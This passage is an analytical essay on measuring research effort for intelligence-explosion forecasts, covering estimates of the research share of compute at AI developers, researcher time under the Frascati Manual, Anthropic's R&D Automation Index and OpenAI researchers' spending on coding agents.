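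*r* = growth rate of software / growth rate of research effort

These are continuous growth rates, the natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors. A threefold yearly increase, for example, is a rate of 1.10. On this scale the growth of Cobb–Douglas effort is a simple weighted average:

growth of effort = *w* × growth of compute + (1−*w*) × growth of labour

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reports growth rates of 0.85 for OpenAI's staff and 1.3 for compute spending. These correspond to 2.3-fold and 3.7-fold growth a year. If software improves threefold a year, *r* depends on the input as follows:

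| Input counted | Growth rate of effort | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Staff only | 0.85 | 1.29 |
| Both, compute weight 0.2 | 0.94 | 1.17 |
| Both, compute weight 0.45 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Both, compute weight 0.67 | 1.15 | 0.96 |
| Compute only | 1.30 | 0.85 |

The result crosses 1 at a compute weight of about 0.56. As in Forethought's example, 1 separates progress that speeds up from progress that slows down, if better software raises research effort in the same proportion.

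But if chips are fixed, better software can raise only the labour part of research effort. Under Cobb–Douglas, *r* × (1−*w*) must then exceed 1, which is Whitfill and Wu's condition for σ = 1. With these growth rates, the product falls below 1 for any compute weight above about 0.16. Even Douglas and Verstyuk's weight of 0.2 gives 0.94, and a weight of 0.67 gives about 0.3.

The calculation also treats spending on compute as if it were an amount of compute. Tadepalli estimates that hardware price-performance improves about 1.3-fold a year. If OpenAI's cost per unit of compute fell at that rate, the growth rate of its compute was about 1.56 rather than 1.3, and *r* with a weight of 0.67 falls from 0.96 to 0.83.

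The output is even more uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5-fold a year for small-scale training to tenfold for all the methods that developers use. With a compute weight of 0.67 and the original growth rates, *r* then ranges from 0.35 to 2.0. Raising the estimate of progress from threefold to 3.5-fold is enough to move *r* from 0.96 to 1.09. Nobody can tell from these figures alone whether *r* is above 1, but counting only staff clearly makes it look higher.

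The same paper has a test that depends less on the choice of inputs. With *r* at 1, it calculates that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch's capabilities index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Based on companies' reports of how much AI speeds up their engineers, the paper roughly estimates that the actual effect is 9% and suggests that it has been rising. Using the *r* for staff only would lower the threshold to 12%, and using the *r* for compute only would raise it to 18%, so 9% is too low in either case. An effect of 9% would be enough if *r* were about 1.7 or higher, but that would require software to be improving much faster than threefold a year.

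### Running experiments and running AI researchers

So far *K* has covered all R&D compute, but developers use that compute for two purposes. Some chips run experiments, and others run AI systems that write code, propose ideas and analyse results. The second group supplies labour, even though developers record it as compute.

Suppose a company has 100 units of R&D compute, with 90 for experiments and 10 for AI labour, and then buys 100 more. If it keeps the same split, experiments and AI labour both double. If it gives all the new chips to AI labour, that labour grows 11-fold and experiments don't grow. R&D compute doubles in both cases, but if a lack of experiments is limiting progress, the company gains far less in the second. A forecaster who adds AI researchers to *L* without removing their chips from *K* will count those chips twice.

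Tadepalli models only the compute that runs AI labour. In his model, research consists of many tasks, some of which only humans can do. AI progress includes better capability, which lets AI do a larger share of the tasks, and better efficiency, which gets more work out of each chip on the tasks AI can already do. The model avoids the assumption in simpler models that enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one, for example that some number of first-year students could match the researcher who led OpenAI's original GPT models.

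An explosion requires AI to improve in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks faster, but the tasks left to humans still limit research. With the elasticity of 0.61 between tasks that Tadepalli uses, unlimited AI labour can raise research output about sixfold when humans must do half the tasks, and about 370-fold when they must do a tenth. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks, and the amount of AI labour doesn't grow. The weight on AI labour also rises as AI takes over more tasks, so a fixed weight estimated from past data would become outdated.

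To estimate capability, Tadepalli combines METR's time horizons with the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests. He calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. Capability and efficiency improvements each have their own version of *r*, and both must exceed 1 for an explosion. The value for capability is well above 1, at 3.45, but the value for efficiency is only 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07, where 0.86 is the growth rate of staff. In simulations that allow for uncertainty in all the inputs, both exceed 1 in 49% of cases, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion.

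The efficiency result depends on leaving out experiment compute. Tadepalli's appendix puts the growth rate of effort at 1.15 when experiment compute is included, and using that figure lowers the efficiency result to 0.80. He treats 1.15 as the top of his range, but sets the bottom at 0.64 only to make the range symmetrical. If effort had definitely grown at 1.15, efficiency would pass in only about 29% of cases under his other assumptions, so an explosion could happen in at most that share. He acknowledges that experiment compute could be one of the biggest bottlenecks and that his model omits it.

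*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* instead treats human researchers, experiment compute and the inference compute that runs AI researchers as separate inputs and weights each by its share of spending. It adjusts AI labour for quality by raising capability to a power of about 0.15 to 0.3 on the scale of Epoch's index. The effect of one extra index point on research effort is then this power times AI labour's share of research spending.

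Reaching the 15% threshold would therefore require AI labour to take up at least half of all research spending, even with the most favourable power. The rough estimate of 9% would imply a share of 30–60%. Checking whether companies spend that much on AI labour would require figures for how much inference compute they use for research, but the paper found no public data on this.

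## Measuring the research share of compute

AI developers rarely publish their research share, *s*, so analysts have to estimate it from press reports, company accounts and occasional disclosures. They must first decide which uses of a company's chips count as R&D.

### Sorting the workloads

Final training runs and experiments are R&D compute by any definition, but synthetic data is harder to classify. A developer produces it by running an existing model and saving the output to train the next one. This uses chips in the same way as serving customers, so a company that divides its records into "training" and "inference" may count it as inference, which lowers *s*. Reinforcement learning raises the same problem. A model attempts tasks many times, and the developer reinforces whatever led to good results. These attempts, called rollouts, also require running the model. Synthetic data and rollouts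 both belong in R&D compute because their purpose is to produce a better model.

Compute used to serve a chatbot's free users is deployment compute. An analyst who subtracts only the cost of serving paying customers will count it as research and overstate *s*.

Internal use of models includes both research, such as AI agents debugging training code, and other work, such as agents drafting contracts for the legal department. The amount of internal use can change quickly. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month, a rate that would increase it about 16-fold in four months.

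The made-up company below triples its compute in a year.

| Workload | Year 0 | Year 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 10 | 30 |
| Experiments | 25 | 70 |
| Synthetic data | 5 | 20 |
| Rollouts | 5 | 45 |
| AI agents doing research | 5 | 45 |
| Free access | 10 | 20 |
| Paying customers | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 100 | 300 |

If an analyst counts the first five rows as R&D, *s* rises from 50% to 70%. Without the research agents, it rises from 45% to 55%. If the analyst counts only final runs and experiments, *s* falls from 35% to 33%. If the analyst counts everything except compute used for paying customers, it rises from 60% to 77%. The classification can therefore change whether *s* rises or falls, as well as its level.

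Analysts must also decide whether to count the compute that other companies use to serve a developer's models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models, and Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Anthropic pays for the compute behind these sales, which made up roughly 10% of its total in 2025. OpenAI did not pay for the compute Microsoft used to serve its models, which may have equalled up to 25% of OpenAI's own compute. If OpenAI used half its own compute for R&D, including the full 25% would lower its research share from 50% to 40%.

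### Press reports and prospectuses

Longterm Wiki summarises an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute and $2 billion on inference in 2024. That puts *s* at about 71%. Final training runs cost about $500 million, so experiment compute was about 64% of the total.

Denain and Wu had firmer figures for R&D spending at MiniMax and Z.ai, because both companies disclosed them when they sold shares to the public in January 2026. They had to estimate the cost of the final runs from the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that each run took:

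cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilisation) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. Suppose a hypothetical model takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train on Nvidia H800 chips, each of which can perform about 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP an hour. At 25% utilisation and $2.25 per chip-hour, the run takes 3.4 million chip-hours and costs about $7.6 million. Denain and Wu allow for utilisation of 15–35% in ordinary training and prices of $1.50–3.00, so the same run could cost from $3.6 million to $17 million.

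Final training runs took an estimated 22.6% of MiniMax's R&D compute spending, about twice the share at OpenAI or Z.ai. This estimate depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. At the middle estimate of $18 million, Hailuo 02 accounts for about 40% of the company's spending on final runs. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the 22.6% to about 12%, which is too low because the R&D total still includes the cost of the experiments behind Hailuo.

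Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final training runs, since they can copy methods the leaders have already tested. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't. If the prediction is right, a company's experiment compute will grow more slowly than its R&D compute while it falls behind, and faster while it moves into the lead.

Epoch AI has also compared R&D compute with inference at these companies. Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D compute and $9 million on inference in the first half of 2025, a research share of 95%. MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $38 million on inference in the first three quarters, a share of 79%. Both had small revenues and few customers. An industry average would therefore depend on whether it weighted companies equally or by size.

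Even figures from prospectuses need checking. Epoch's comparison gives MiniMax's R&D compute as $142 million for three quarters, while Denain and Wu give $141 million for the same three quarters plus the one before. Both figures can be right only if they use different definitions of R&D compute. Z.ai's figure covers rented compute but not the hardware the company owns, so its R&D spending was probably higher.

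OpenAI's research share of compute seems to have fallen in 2025, from 71% to about 50%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute that year at roughly half R&D and half inference. OpenAI's reported spending on cloud compute rose 2.4-fold, from $6.8 billion to $16.3 billion, but at those shares its spending on R&D compute rose only 1.7-fold.

These figures make *h* about −0.4 in the earlier formula for a drifting share, so a trend fitted to OpenAI's total spending would have a slope about 40% too low. This estimate uses two years of data and a rounded split. If R&D's share in 2025 was 55%, *h* was about −0.3.

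### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's research share moved in the opposite direction. On 26 October 2026 the company filed an S-1, the registration document that US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* uses it to divide the company's compute spending:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
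|---|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33bn | $8.95bn | 3.8-fold |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02bn | $2.38bn | 2.3-fold |
| Free access, at most | $0.12bn | $0.64bn | 5.4-fold |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20bn | $5.93bn | 4.9-fold |
| Research share | 52% | 66% | 1.3-fold |

The fourth row is what remains after subtracting the cost of serving customers and the most that free access could have cost. If free access cost nothing, the research share was 56% in the first period and 73% in the second. If it cost the maximum in one period and nothing in the other, *s* could have grown by as little as 1.18-fold or as much as 1.43-fold. The remainder also includes internal use unrelated to research, so the share for R&D alone could be lower than 52% in the first period and 66% in the second.

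With the figures in the table, *h* is about 0.19, close to the 0.2 in the earlier examples. The two extreme cases give 0.12 and 0.26, so a trend fitted to Anthropic's total compute spending over this year would have a slope roughly 12–26% too steep. The drift must also end soon, because *s* would reach 100% in about 20 months if it kept growing 1.29-fold a year from 66%.

Anthropic's research share rose even though its revenue grew 14-fold, because the cost of serving customers fell from 88 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 15 cents a year later. In *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, the podcaster Dwarkesh lists three ways for a developer to increase its revenue tenfold while its compute only triples: higher margins, a higher price for compute, or a larger share of compute for customers. He thought all three were happening across the leading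 developers, and cited OpenAI as evidence for the last. Anthropic's margins rose enough that its customers' share of compute could fall instead.

Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder*, citing the Financial Times, reports that about 25% of Anthropic's capacity serves paying customers and the rest goes to research and training. Taken literally, this makes the research share *s* about 75%, compared with Tom's Hardware's 66%. Most of the difference is probably capacity that serves free users, which the Dagens PS split counts as research.

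The S-1 also provides a check on an earlier estimate that Epoch AI made from press reports. Epoch put Anthropic's R&D compute for 2025 at $4.1 billion, the amount The Information reported the company had spent on training models. Epoch had no direct figure for inference, so it took Anthropic's reported revenue of $4.5 billion and gross margin of 40%, and treated the remaining 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion, as the cost of inference compute. This gave a total of $6.8 billion and a research share of 60%.

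Epoch's estimate of Anthropic's 2025 compute spending was close, about 7% below the $7.3 billion in Anthropic's draft prospectus, as reported by the Wall Street Journal and quoted by the blog thezvi. Its estimate of the research share also fits the half-year figures reasonably well. If Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute over the year, including $1.2 billion in the first half, the research share in the second half was 58%. If it spent 60% of the $7.3 billion on R&D, the second-half share was 64%. Both lie between the 52% of early 2025 and the 66% of early 2026. However, this is a weaker test than the one for the total, and Epoch calls its figures for Anthropic somewhat speculative.

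### A sample week in July

In September 2026, a month before the filing, Anthropic released internal figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three public measures: how much AI R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a developer allocates its compute.

For the third measure, Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in the week of 13 to 20 July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's R&D compute and about 12% of the compute within "AI-driven" R&D. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, explains that when compute advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, so the true safety shares could be higher.

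These percentages are shares of R&D compute, so *s* cannot be calculated from them. But they do set an upper limit on *q*, the fraction of R&D compute that was AI-driven. Safety work took 12% of AI-driven R&D compute and 6% of all R&D compute. Since 0.12*q* cannot exceed 0.06, *q* was at most about one half. Running the AI agents themselves may have taken much less compute, because "AI-driven" R&D could also include experiments that the agents started.

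One week is also too short a sample. Suppose a final training run occupies 40% of a developer's R&D chips for two months and none for the rest of the year. The yearly average is about 7%, but a sample week would show either 40% or 0%. *s* could jump in the same way if the developer borrows chips from deployment for the run.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic also acknowledges that some safety research depends more on people than on compute, and that developers have no standard method for producing comparable figures. Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly and to let outside evaluators embedded in the company monitor them.

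### From dollars to operations

Most of these estimates divide up spending. Fitting a trend requires the growth of R&D compute itself, which also depends on how much compute each dollar buys and how the company uses its chips.

Anthropic's quarterly spending shows how much prices can matter. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* puts compute at 251% of revenue, which was $376 million, in the first quarter of 2025. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* gives $5.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026. For the third, The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* gives $9.9 billion, 382% more than a year earlier. Combined with the half-year and annual totals, these figures give a full series:

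| Quarter | Total compute and infrastructure spending |
|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.9bn |
| Q2 2025 | $1.4bn |
| Q3 2025 | $2.1bn |
| Q4 2025 | $2.9bn |
| Q1 2026 | $3.4bn |
| Q2 2026 | $5.6bn |
| Q3 2026 | $9.9bn |

The series matches the nine-month totals in the amended S-1 that Anthropic filed on 2 November. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* gives $18.8 billion for January to September 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports a 329% increase from a year earlier, which implies $4.4 billion for the same months of 2025.

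Anthropic spent $5 billion of the third quarter's $9.9 billion on short-term capacity, which it said was significantly more expensive than capacity under its multi-year agreements. If short-term capacity cost twice as much per unit, and Anthropic had bought none in the previous quarter, the third quarter's spending bought only as much compute as $7.4 billion would have at the old prices, so compute grew 1.3-fold rather than 1.8-fold. Paying double is plausible, since Dwarkesh calculates that Google is renting chips from SpaceX at roughly twice the spot price, the going rate for short rentals.

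Higher compute prices leave the research share *s* unchanged if a company applies the same average price to the compute used for research and for customers. If it assigns the expensive capacity to customers because their demand made it necessary, *s* falls even though the division of chips between the two uses hasn't changed.

Over longer periods, spending usually understates growth in compute because chips improve. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that Anthropic's spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. He puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year. But a dollar doesn't buy the same amount of compute at both companies. In 2025, Anthropic spent about 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute, yet its data centres had about three-quarters of OpenAI's electrical capacity at the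 end of the year. Epoch AI suggests possible reasons for the difference, including cheaper chips, less power-efficient chips, growth late in the year and different accounting.

Differences in utilisation cause another error. Denain and Wu point out that experiments often leave chips idle, because researchers wait between runs, debug code and restart failed jobs. If final runs take 9.6% of R&D spending and use chips twice as efficiently as other R&D, they perform about 17.5% of the operations.

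A constant difference in utilisation doesn't affect the growth of R&D compute, but a change in the mix of workloads does. Reinforcement learning rollouts use chips less efficiently than ordinary training, though it is unclear by how much. Denain and Wu assume 5–20% utilisation for reinforcement learning in their main text, but 1–10% in their appendix. Suppose utilisation is 10% for reinforcement learning and 25% for other R&D, and reinforcement learning grows from a tenth of R&D spending to half. If R&D spending grows 4.9-fold at constant prices, R&D operations grow only 3.7-fold.

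However, counting operations can understate how much useful work newer chips do. How well chips run a model also depends on their memory and how fast they exchange data. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while ordinary computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Since developers use the same kind of computing for rollouts and research agents, the research value of their chips may have grown faster than the number of operations the chips can perform.

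Spending also comes before the results, so Denain and Wu match each company's R&D spending to models released one quarter later. At Anthropic, spending on research and internal use grew 4.9-fold in a year, or about 1.5-fold a quarter. Matching a model to spending in the quarter of its release would therefore make the input look about 50% larger. This changes only the intercept of a trend fit if the true delay stays the same, but it also changes the slope if developers start releasing models sooner after training them.

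The allocation rule may be the hardest source of error to correct. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it divides the cost. Suppose a company has 100 chips. Its customers need 60 of them for half of each day and 20 for the other half, and researchers use the rest. Researchers use 60% of the chip-hours. But if the company assigns the full cost of the 60 chips needed at peak to serving customers, R&D's share of the cost is 40%.

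Unused capacity also complicates measurement of the research share. Anthropic says it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and warns that new hardware may arrive before the revenue it will support. If a company records unused chips as R&D, its research share will jump after each large delivery, even if it runs no extra experiments. An outsider cannot tell this jump apart from a real shift towards research.

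### From single companies to the world

Calculating a research share for the whole world requires knowing both how much compute each developer has and how it divides that compute. Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, in H100-equivalents, cover the first part for five developers:

| Developer | Middle estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
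| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The middle estimates add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the roughly 16 million running worldwide. That worldwide total assumes chips start running one quarter after they are sold. Epoch AI calculates that with a two-quarter delay, about 12 million would have been running, which would raise the five developers' share to 51%.

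The estimates are more reliable for levels than for growth. OpenAI disclosed electrical capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into numbers of chips by assuming that OpenAI added the same mix of Nvidia models that Nvidia was selling at the time. It made a second estimate from OpenAI's reported spending and typical rental prices. The two methods nearly agree for the end of 2025, giving 1.74 million and 1.64 million chips, but for the end of 2024 they give 384,000 and 506,000. OpenAI's compute therefore grew 4.5-fold in 2025 by the first method and 3.2-fold by the second.

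Epoch estimates Anthropic's compute from spending for the end of 2024 and from electrical capacity for the end of 2025. The capacity figure comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. The two estimates imply 5.7-fold growth in a year, while reported spending grew 2.7-fold. The change of method could explain some of the difference.

Less is known about Google and Meta, whose AI laboratories share chips with other parts of the business. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud division, which serves outside customers but also sells access to Google's Gemini models. Outside estimates for mid-2025 suggest that Meta split its compute about equally between frontier AI and the systems that choose posts and adverts. Epoch AI is unsure how much of DeepMind's research supports Google's core business rather than frontier AI.

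There appear to be no public figures for how DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs or SpaceXAI divide their compute between R&D and deployment. If OpenAI used 50% of its chips for R&D and Anthropic 60%, the two together used about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, or 10% of the 16 million running worldwide. The other three could have added between zero and 3.2 million. The five developers' R&D would therefore have taken between 10% and 30% of the world's AI compute, before accounting for uncertainty in the chip estimates. Smaller developers, universities and other companies would add an unknown amount.

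The trend in the world's research share is even less certain than its level, because changes inside a company can offset changes in its size. By Epoch's preferred method, OpenAI's total compute grew 4.5-fold in 2025. If R&D's share fell from 71% to 50%, the company's R&D compute grew about 3.2-fold, close to the threefold growth in the world's AI compute. OpenAI's R&D would have used nearly the same fraction of the world's chips as before, even though OpenAI as a whole used a larger one. The 3.2-fold growth in R&D compute is much faster than the 1.7-fold growth in R&D spending, partly because chips became more cost-effective and partly because the chip estimates compare year-ends while the spending figures cover whole years.

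Rented chips add a risk of double counting. In 2026, SpaceXAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic. A worldwide data series has to count those chips under Anthropic, because Anthropic decides whether to use them to run experiments or serve customers.

### What an annual series would need

CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes evidence on the automation of AI research as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". The same is largely true of the research share, although share offerings now force some companies to publish their total spending. To make a series that forecasters could use, each developer would have to report for every year:

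- chip-hours, by type of chip, for final training runs, experiments, synthetic data, rollouts, research agents, other internal use, free access and paying customers;
- the rule for dividing shared and idle chips, with earlier years recalculated whenever the rule changes;
- average utilisation for each workload;
- spending under long-term and short-term contracts, so that analysts can separate prices from quantities;
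- the compute that cloud partners use to run the developer's models.

Developers could keep their chip-hours confidential and still provide a useful series if an outside auditor saw the figures and released only the percentages and the growth of the total. Auditors would also need to check that companies classify workloads consistently, since reclassifying rollouts from inference to training would look like a shift towards research.

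The series would need several years of data before it could show a reliable trend. If each year's figure for *s* could be wrong by 10% in either direction, errors alone could make the share appear to grow 1.22-fold in one year, almost as much as the 1.29-fold rise at Anthropic. Over four years, the same errors would distort the apparent growth rate by only about 5% a year.

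## Measuring researcher time, human and AI

Research effort also includes researcher time, which governments have measured for decades. Most follow the Frascati Manual, a rulebook for R&D statistics from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The current edition appeared in 2015.

### What official statistics count as research

In the manual, R&D means creative and systematic work that people do to add to the stock of knowledge or to find new applications for it. An activity counts only if it passes five tests:

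- It aims at findings that are new to the field or industry.
- It relies on original ideas rather than routine.
- Nobody can be sure beforehand of the result, or of the time and money it will take.
- Somebody plans it, budgets for it and records what happens.
- Other people could reproduce the result or use it elsewhere.

A software project counts only if finishing it requires a scientific or technical advance, so a new app built with familiar tools doesn't qualify.

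Statisticians convert people into full-time equivalents by dividing the hours they spend on R&D by the hours in a normal full-time job, usually over a year. Someone who spends 30% of a full-time job on R&D counts as 0.3, and someone who works full-time on R&D but leaves after six months counts as 0.5.

Now take a made-up engineer at an AI company who divides a 40-hour week between a chatbot app and the models behind it:

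| Task | Hours | R&D? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a feature to the app | 12 | No, the methods are familiar |
| Fixing faults that customers reported | 4 | No |
| Testing a new way to select training data | 10 | Yes |
| Supervising a final training run that uses the new method at full scale for the first time | 10 | Yes, while the result is uncertain |
| Retraining an old model on newer documents with the same recipe | 4 | No |

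Twenty of the engineer's hours count as R&D, so the engineer is 0.5 of a full-time equivalent. Whether the final training run should count is debatable. A statistician who considers it production of a finished model would put the engineer at 0.25, while one who counts all work on models as R&D would put the engineer at 0.6. In a headcount, the engineer counts as 1 under any of these definitions.

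For a trend fit, the level of this fraction matters less than whether it changes. If a company's technical staff double in a year while the average fraction of their week spent on R&D rises from 40% to 50%, research time grows 2.5-fold. A changing research share of compute causes the same problem. Full-time equivalents don't count overtime, because the manual caps each person at 1, so a researcher who goes from 40 to 60 hours a week adds nothing to the total.

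### Proxies for research staff

Statistical offices keep individual companies' answers confidential, so forecasters who want figures for OpenAI or Anthropic have to use proxies.

| Proxy | Main source of error |
|---|---|
| Total staff | Includes sales, legal and support staff, but often not contractors |
| Technical staff | Includes engineers who work only on products |
| Job postings | Don't show who leaves, and one posting can fill several positions |
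| Paper authors | Leave out people whose research the company keeps secret |
| R&D pay divided by a wage | Can mistake higher pay for more researchers |

Total staff counts are the easiest to find. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) presented a database with staff counts from media reports. In late 2025, those counts implied that OpenAI's staff were growing 1.7-fold a year and Anthropic's threefold. For OpenAI, counts from market-research firms such as LeadiQ and RocketReach, which don't publish their methods, agreed with the media reports until the end of 2023 but were later about twice as high. If that gap opened evenly over two years, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.4-fold a year by the firms' count, close to the 2.3-fold in Tadepalli's calculation. An OpenAI researcher has cautioned against the higher numbers. For Anthropic, the media counts started below the firms'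 counts and the gap has narrowed, so the firms' figures imply less than threefold annual growth.

This disagreement can affect *r* more than the choice of weights does. If software improves threefold a year and staff are the only input, *r* is 2.1 when OpenAI's staff grow 1.7-fold a year and 1.3 when they grow 2.4-fold. In the earlier table, raising the weight on compute from zero to 100% lowered *r* only from 1.29 to 0.85.

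A count of technical staff would be closer to research effort, but companies differ on whom they include. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a "researcher" is anyone in the research organisation, including some people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The Frascati Manual would call this group R&D personnel, which includes technicians and support staff as well as researchers.

Job postings can show what kind of people a company wants before they appear in any headcount, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists a daily archive of postings at OpenAI and Anthropic. But postings measure intended hires, while research effort depends on how many people are at work. A company replacing many people who leave may advertise as many jobs as one that is growing quickly.

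Counting papers or their authors has the advantage of including universities. But Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, point out that a count for one field still omits what that field borrows from others. Language models commonly use residual connections, which let information bypass some layers of a network, a technique that owes much to computer vision research. A count of language-processing papers leaves that research out, but adding every computer vision paper would include a lot of research unrelated to language models.

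Ho and Whitfill make a similar criticism of counts limited to the leading laboratories, since those laboratories also use ideas from academic research. They suspect that academic researchers and their compute have grown more slowly than the laboratories', in which case these counts would overstate the growth of total effort and underestimate *r*. Suppose the laboratories and everyone else start with equal research effort, and the laboratories' effort grows 2.3-fold a year while everyone else's grows 1.1-fold. Total effort then grows 1.7-fold in the first year. After five years, the laboratories account for about 98% of the total, and leaving out everyone else hardly changes the measured growth. The error is therefore largest in the early years of a series. It may also be smaller than this example suggests, since outside ideas may be less useful if nobody knows whether they work at the scale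 of frontier models, as Ho and Whitfill acknowledge.

Bloom and colleagues calculate "effective researchers" by dividing R&D pay by a wage, but the right wage is hard to choose in AI. Suppose an AI company's research payroll triples in a year, its average pay rises by 50%, and skilled wages in the wider economy rise by 4%. Dividing by the company's own pay gives a twofold increase in researchers, while dividing by the general wage gives a 2.9-fold increase. The larger figure is reasonable if the company hired better people, but the smaller one is right if rivals were simply bidding for the same people. Pay in shares makes the measurement harder still, because its recorded cost can rise with the company's valuation.

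Direct records of researchers' time would avoid most of these errors. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) say they want companies to track how researchers allocate their time, among other metrics. OpenAI has published a little of this data. The November update to its *Research acceleration* reports that documented workweeks on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, partly through hiring and partly because existing researchers moved into the area. A headcount would have missed the researchers who moved, and a forecaster who counts only work on capabilities should subtract them.

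### How much research Claude leads

The Frascati Manual counts only people as R&D personnel. If a company replaced an engineer with an AI agent, its personnel count would fall by one, even if the same work got done. The agent's running costs would appear only in the company's R&D spending.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index to measure this missing labour. It builds on Ho's proposal in *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D*, named after a US database that breaks occupations down into tasks. The Epoch AI taxonomy divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating.

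Anthropic rates its R&D tasks on Epoch's scale of automation levels. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj explains that AL0 means AI plays no part. At AL3 ("collaborates"), AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4 ("leads"), it completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises, and at AL5 it works with no human involvement. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, but no area Anthropic measured had reached full autonomy.

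Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. If a newer model gives such work higher ratings than an older one did, the index will rise without any change in the work.

A forecaster can't use the 26% as a quantity of labour. The share at AL4 can jump when many tasks move from just below the threshold to just above it, so a 26-fold rise in six months doesn't mean that Claude did 26 times as much work. The share also depends on how tasks are weighted. If AI leads 26 of 100 tasks, and those take a person one hour each while the others take four hours each, it leads only 8% of the work measured in hours.

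Even a share measured in hours doesn't determine how much time AI saves. Suppose people spend a fifth as long supervising the 26% of work that Claude leads as they once spent doing it. If AI saves no time on the rest, the same research takes 79% as long as before, so researchers work 1.26 times as fast. If AI also halves the time for the 64% at AL3, they work 2.1 times as fast, but the index has the same value.

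The index also shows little about which decisions people keep. OpenAI used Epoch's taxonomy to sort its own agents' output, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of it. As in Tadepalli's model, the tasks left to people could then limit overall progress. Outsiders have had trouble checking Anthropic's claims in more detail. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

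### What OpenAI's researchers spend on agents

OpenAI publishes a more direct measure of AI labour, the value of the coding agents its researchers use each day. The figures below are for 2026.

| Month | Median researcher | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| July | $162 | |
| Mid-August | Over $600 | Over $7,000 |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

The July figure comes from dev.ua's *OpenAI revealed how much its researchers spend on programming AI agents*, and the September and October figures come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

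Epoch AI estimated the monthly doubling using breakpoint fits, in which the trend line can change slope partway through, on the data available in early October, so the doubling time describes only the most recent stretch. Willison (2026) describes OpenAI's chart of the median as almost flat in early summer, then climbing steeply from late July. His best guess is that staff had gained access to the model that later became GPT-6 Astra.

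Growth in the median has since slowed. The median rose almost fourfold between July and mid-August, another 2.5-fold by September and another 1.6-fold by October. The 90th percentile rose 1.6-fold between mid-August and September, then 2.1-fold by October. Total agent use may still be doubling every month if the heaviest users account for most of it, but a forecaster who follows only the median would conclude that it is levelling off.

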